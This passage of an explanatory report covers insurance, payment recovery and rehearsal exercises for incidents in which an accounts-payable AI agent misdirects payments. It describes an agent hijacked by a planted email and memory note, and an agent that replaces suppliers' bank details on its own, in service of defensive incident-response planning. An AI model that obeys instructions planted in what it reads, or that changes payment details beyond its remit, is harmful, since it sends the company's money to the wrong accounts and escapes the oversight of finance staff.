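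### How insurers have changed their wording

Older policies often don't mention AI, a situation insurers call "silent AI". In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policy forms, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that the main form removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, and expects disputes over how broadly those words apply.

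*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These figures don't measure how many companies have lost cover. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that sells tools to underwriters, warns in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers don't necessarily apply every exclusion they file. The main ISO form is for general liability insurance, which wouldn't normally refund misdirected payments even without the exclusion. The exclusion would matter more if an agent controlled machinery and somebody got hurt.

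If the company's D&O policy contains Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion, the insurer could cite it when shareholders sue directors over the payments, whether the agent was hijacked or malfunctioned. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says Berkley introduced the exclusion in 2025 for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), it applies to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions. That definition plainly includes the accounts-payable agent. Jones Day advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions for security failures and incidental use of AI, and notes that courts read exclusions narrowly.

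Cyber insurers have mostly done the opposite. In September 2026, Beazley added an endorsement (an amendment to a policy) that expressly addresses AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Insurtech Insights reports that Coalition's endorsement covers security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions sent through deepfakes or other AI. The second part deals with criminals who use AI to send instructions, so it doesn't clearly cover an ordinary email that a company's own AI acts on.

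Insurance limits for AI claims can also be low. The insurance broker Assured (2026) cites a Financial Times report that QBE and Beazley have capped payments for certain AI risks, including unauthorised use of a company's AI systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's article, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they claimed to cover 53% of the combinations, excluded 20% and left 27% unclear. The researchers relied largely on marketing material, so actual policies probably cover less. At renewal, a company should ask its insurers to confirm in writing whether misleading an AI agent counts as misleading a person, and whether planted instructions count as unauthorised access.

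### Recovering the money from others

A company can usually demand money back from someone who received it by mistake or through fraud, but a thief will probably have moved it on. If an employee misaligned the rows in a spreadsheet, each genuine supplier holds a payment meant for another supplier, and most will return it or deduct it from their next invoice. The spreadsheet error could therefore leave the company with the smallest final loss, even though it has the weakest insurance claim.

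A bank is rarely liable for a payment order that its customer's own system sent. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted for business transfers, a bank can usually treat an order as genuine if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer. If the payee's name and account number don't match, the bank can usually rely on the number unless it knows about the mismatch. The customer has a better claim if a thief used a stolen key and the bank skipped an agreed check. The UK requires banks to reimburse many people who are tricked into making payments, up to £85,000, but the scheme covers only consumers, very small businesses and small charities.

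The model provider and the software vendor will usually cite their contracts, because business software contracts commonly limit liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the company pays the vendor $60,000 a year and the model provider $15,000, it might recover at most $75,000 of the missing $440,000, and only by showing that both broke their contracts. Large customers sometimes negotiate a higher limit for security breaches.

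The strength of the company's claim against a vendor also depends on the cause. The company has a good argument if attackers got in through a tool the vendor had failed to secure, but a poor one if the company let a single agent both change bank details and send payments to the new account. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the company's rights against others, so the company should consult the insurer before settling with a vendor.

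### Notifying insurers before the cause is known

Crime policies commonly require notice as soon as possible after the company discovers a loss. Many count a loss as discovered once the company knows enough for a reasonable person to assume that a covered loss has happened, even if it doesn't yet know the details. In the payment example, discovery could be at 14:00, when the clerk sees 24 payments to newly changed accounts.

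Cyber and liability policies often also require notice before the policy period ends or shortly afterwards. In many US states, an insurer can refuse a claim for late notice only if it shows that the delay harmed it, but courts often enforce these end-of-period deadlines strictly. So the company should send notice on the same day to every insurer whose policy might cover the loss, using the statement of facts it has prepared for the authorities. Cyber insurers may refuse to pay for investigators they haven't approved, so the company should call the insurer before hiring any, but it shouldn't wait for that call to hold the payments and copy the evidence.

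Early descriptions of the cause can affect the claim. In the Blue Compass case, the insurer attached the dealer's proof of loss, the form that sets out a claim, to its request to dismiss the lawsuit, and the Fifth Circuit said the trial court could properly consider it. Internal messages can also reach the insurer if there is a lawsuit. The insurer may cite a finance director's message that "the agent glitched" as evidence that there was no fraud, or use one that says "we fell for a fake supplier" to apply the $100,000 limit.

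Internal messages should therefore separate facts from theories, as the reports to authorities do. Staff shouldn't delete an early guess that turns out to be wrong, or choose the cause with the largest insurance payout, because the company can lose its cover over a false statement. The insurers should also receive every correction that goes to the authorities.

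## How can a joint response be tested before it is needed?

A company can rehearse its response in a tabletop exercise, where people talk through a fictional incident, and test its systems in technical drills. To test a *joint* response, the exercise should hide the cause, because players who know they face an attack don't have to decide whether to look for one. Few published exercises for AI incidents hide the cause, and the accounts below don't report how quickly or accurately the players responded. There is also little evidence that exercises improve real responses, and the closest evidence comes from airline pilots.

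### Exercises designed for AI incidents

In-Q-Tel's tabletop exercise features an AI tool that fails without being attacked. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2023 run with students at the US National Defense University, who are mostly mid-career officers and officials. They played an intelligence agency's response team, with roles such as data scientist, senior analyst, lawyer and deputy director. The agency had used an AI tool to check whether a video was fake, and a report alleged that the tool was unreliable. With an invasion of Taiwan apparently imminent, the team went ahead with the intelligence anyway and turned out to be wrong.

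The student who played the analyst wanted others to see "a tool failure and not an intelligence failure", and argued with the data scientist about it. Real staff also have reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame their own team. The student also thought the team had decided slowly because its members didn't know each other. The article reports players' impressions and gives no times or scores.

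In-Q-Tel has some reason to concentrate on failures, since 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents involved no attacker, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026). But those incidents occurred between 1988 and 2021, before companies gave AI agents access to payments. The slides also list nine topics that a response policy should cover, including how to reproduce an incident, how to document who has handled the evidence, and when to watch a system instead of stepping in. An exercise can test whether staff know their own policy on each.

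CISA's exercises start from a security incident. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for a four-hour exercise in responding to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the exercise helped CISA and the companies learn whom to contact in an incident. That knowledge would have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI in July 2026.

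A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The following January, CISA (2025) published the finished playbook on voluntary information sharing. Neither exercise appears to have measured response times.

RAND, a US research organisation, has come closest to running an exercise that hides the cause from players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario run four times with 50 participants in total, including current and former officials. Players advised the US president on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people. They learnt only in the second half that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

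The players' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed, and some were incompatible. They wanted to deter China from further aggression if it had attacked, but wanted its help if AI agents had gone rogue. They also looked for steps that made sense whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Some asked for a way to tell an accidental attack from an intentional one. The agents were responsible in all four runs, so the exercise can't show whether players would have recognised a different cause.

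NIST's workshop in May 2026 was a discussion, not an exercise. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed one strand of work on attacks against AI and another on its misuse or malfunction. A company that practised only those two cases would never rehearse the hours when nobody knows which one it is facing. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Saul suggests including machine-learning engineers in tabletop exercises because recovery depends on them and they may never have taken part in a response.

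SANS, which sells security training, has published nine readiness questions based on the Hugging Face break-in. It asks, for example, whether anybody would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and whether the team has practised handling two serious incidents in the same week. Teams can time many of the answers, but SANS calls the questions a self-check, "not an audit". None of them covers whether a team could tell an attack from a mistake by its own agent.

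### An exercise with a hidden cause

In this invented exercise, two groups work through the payment example in separate rooms. In one version an attacker hijacked the agent, and in the other the agent replaced the bank details by itself, using an old file. Each group has an incident commander, a machine-learning engineer, and people from security, operations, finance, legal and communications. A facilitator releases the facts, and a note-taker records each decision and when it was made.

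The organisers should pair people with similar jobs and experience, then toss a coin to decide who in each pair joins which group. They should describe the exercise as a payment problem, without mentioning attacks or the second version. The first 30 minutes run in real time, and the facilitator then moves the clock forward to each checkpoint.

| Time in the story | Hijacked agent | Agent that failed on its own | Decisions to record |
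|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A clerk reports 24 payments to newly changed accounts. Another leaves every five minutes | The same | Whether to hold payments, and whom to call |
| 14:10 | An employee uploaded a supplier file at 11:40. The agent owner wants to restart the agent | The same | Whether to allow it, and what to copy first |
| 14:30 | At 11:50, the agent read an outside email about updating suppliers' bank details | The same | The chance of an attacker, and which track leads |
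| 16:00 | In replays, the agent changes the details in 17 of 20 runs with the email and 1 of 20 without it | It changes them in 17 of 20 runs with the email and 16 of 20 without it | A new estimate, and whether to change the lead |
| 18:30 | Suppliers don't recognise the new accounts | Suppliers say these are accounts they used years ago | What to tell banks, insurers and authorities |
| 09:00 the next day | The agent's memory contains a planted note | Its memory shows that it turned to an old file after some payments bounced | The final estimate, and whether to restart the agent |

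Some of the facts the group receives depend on what it has already done. If it restarted the agent without copying the memory, the facilitator says at 09:00 that the notes are gone. If it didn't save the email and the agent's settings, it gets no replay results. The group then has to decide with the evidence it has left, as it would in a real incident.

The supplier file is a false lead in both versions, while the email is a false lead only in the second, where it is a genuine reminder that made no real difference. A group that stops at the first suspicious item will get the cause wrong in at least one version.

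### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to containment | Minutes from the clerk's report until no more wrong payments can leave |
| Time until both tracks are working | Minutes from the report until a named person in each track has begun a first task |
| Evidence lost | How many of the seven kinds of evidence listed earlier the group destroyed or let expire before copying |
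| Accuracy and confidence about the cause | The squared error of the group's estimate at each checkpoint |
| Missed notices | Notices that were late, unsent or presented a guess as a fact, out of all those due |

These times start at the clerk's report, so the company has to test separately how quickly its real alarms notice a problem.

The squared error, known as the Brier score, measures accuracy and confidence together:

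*score = (stated chance of an attacker − result)²*

Each group's score is the squared difference between the probability it gave for an attack and the result, which is 1 if there was an attacker and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better. A group that says 90% in both versions scores 0.01 in the hijacked one and 0.81 in the other, an average of 0.41. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. If the company tested only hijackings, it would give excellent scores to people who suspect an attack every time, even though they would do worse than always saying 50% across both versions.

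An incident can have more than one cause, so the note-taker should also record whether the group noticed that one agent could both change bank details and pay into the new accounts. That access contributed to the loss in both versions.

Both groups have the same evidence at 14:30, so their estimates should be similar. If one says 20% and the other 80%, the difference comes from the people, and the organisers should allow for that when comparing later scores. With only one group per version, even a large difference might be due to one confident speaker. The company can repeat the exercise a few months later with a new story and give each group the other type of cause.

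The test should also measure how long each group keeps the agent offline. Otherwise, a group could get a perfect containment time by shutting everything down and never restarting it.

### Technical drills

Participants in a tabletop exercise can say "we revoke the key", but this doesn't show that they can revoke it quickly or that payments will stop. Few organisations in ISACA's poll regularly tested a shutdown process, so many companies should expect their first drill to go badly.

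To test **credential revocation**, staff revoke the agent's key while it is doing a harmless task and record the time of its last successful request, counting sessions that were already open. They should practise on a test system, then repeat the drill on the live one at a quiet hour, because only the live drill shows whether payroll depends on the same key. SANS asks when a company last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper".

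**Staff can practice running the process by hand.** The agent stays off for half a day while clerks pay real invoices. Suppose the plan assumes they can pay 60 a day, but the drill shows they can pay only 40. A backlog of 200 would take five days to clear instead of just over three, even if no new invoices arrived. The drill may also show that only the agent has a login for the bank.

To test data recovery, operations restores yesterday's supplier records to a separate system and counts the genuine updates that are missing. Security can also put a harmless marked note in a test agent's memory before the backup, to check whether staff notice that the note returns when the memory is restored.

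**Replaying an agent's logs** tests whether the team can reconstruct what the agent read and did. Someone picks a random task from three weeks ago, and the team tries to replay it. Most of 20 unedited runs should give the original result. At the NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity warned that investigations collapse unless, before the incident, the company captured what it needs to reproduce the agent's behaviour. The team should also check that the AI model it plans to use for the analysis will accept logs containing real attack commands.

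A company can extend the replay drill to test its investigators. It could give them 20 logs of harmful actions by a test agent, ten with a planted instruction and ten where the agent failed on its own. If they report an attack in eight of the logs with a planted instruction and one of the others, they are about eight times as likely to report an attack when there is one. The company could use that ratio in the Bayes calculation instead of an invented figure, but it is a rough estimate. Because only ten logs had no attack, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 45%.

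### Do exercises improve real responses?

Participants usually like exercises, but that is weak evidence that the exercises work. According to Girven, RAND ran its AI crisis exercises 52 times in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Those sessions provide a lot of material on how people reason about such crises, but they can't show whether the players would handle a real one better than people who hadn't taken part.

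An exercise can identify the right problems without fixing them. In July 2004, US officials rehearsed the response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and the response was still badly flawed, partly because agencies hadn't finished the plans that came out of the exercise. Companies should give every problem an owner and a deadline, then repeat the part of the exercise that failed.

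Research on pilots comes closer to the problem of a hidden cause. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested how 30 airline pilots responded to simulated attacks on their instruments. Most treated the attacks as faults. Their training helped them fly safely, but many lost time on diagnosis because the attacks didn't behave like the faults they knew. In each scenario, at least a third of the pilots switched off the affected system, even when it was an important safety system.

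Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought simulator training for attacks would be valuable. The study didn't train and retest them, so this is only their opinion. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues also review earlier research, which found that simulators add to what pilots learn in real aircraft. But in other studies, pilots struggled with well-rehearsed procedures when an emergency came unexpectedly, and some evidence supports making training varied and unpredictable. These findings are a good argument for hiding the cause in an exercise, though they come from mechanical emergencies.

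Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, used a design much like the two-group exercise. They randomly assigned pilots to fly an approach with or without an attack on a navigation signal, and told them that the study was about cockpit design. Each pilot flew once with a warning of a possible cyberattack and once without. The table shows how many turned at the wrong point:

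| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| No attack | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The pilots under attack made more mistakes, even though they had far more flying experience on average. The correct warning seems to have improved pilots' decisions and the false one to have worsened them, but the groups were too small to establish either effect. The effect on the pilots' own workload ratings was clearer. A false warning raised the average from 24 to 37 out of 100, while a correct one lowered it from 49 to 42. Telling staff "this might be an attack" can therefore make their work harder when there is no attack, and a company can see that effect only if some of its exercises have no attacker.

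Some pilots worried that practising with simulated attacks could teach crews to distrust or ignore their instruments. Similarly, if a hacker turns out to be the cause in every company exercise, staff may learn to keep a harmless agent offline for days.

Pilots have several advantages that teams responding to AI agent incidents may lack. Manufacturers have tested aircraft extensively and written checklists for known faults, but an agent can behave differently after a model update, so last spring's replay drill may be a poor guide to how it behaves today. Airline pilots also have to pass simulator checks once or twice a year, whereas an accounts clerk may never have practised stopping an agent. An agent, unlike an aircraft, can also read the exercise script. If the organisers email it to a mailbox that the accounts-payable agent monitors, the agent may treat the fictional bank details as real.
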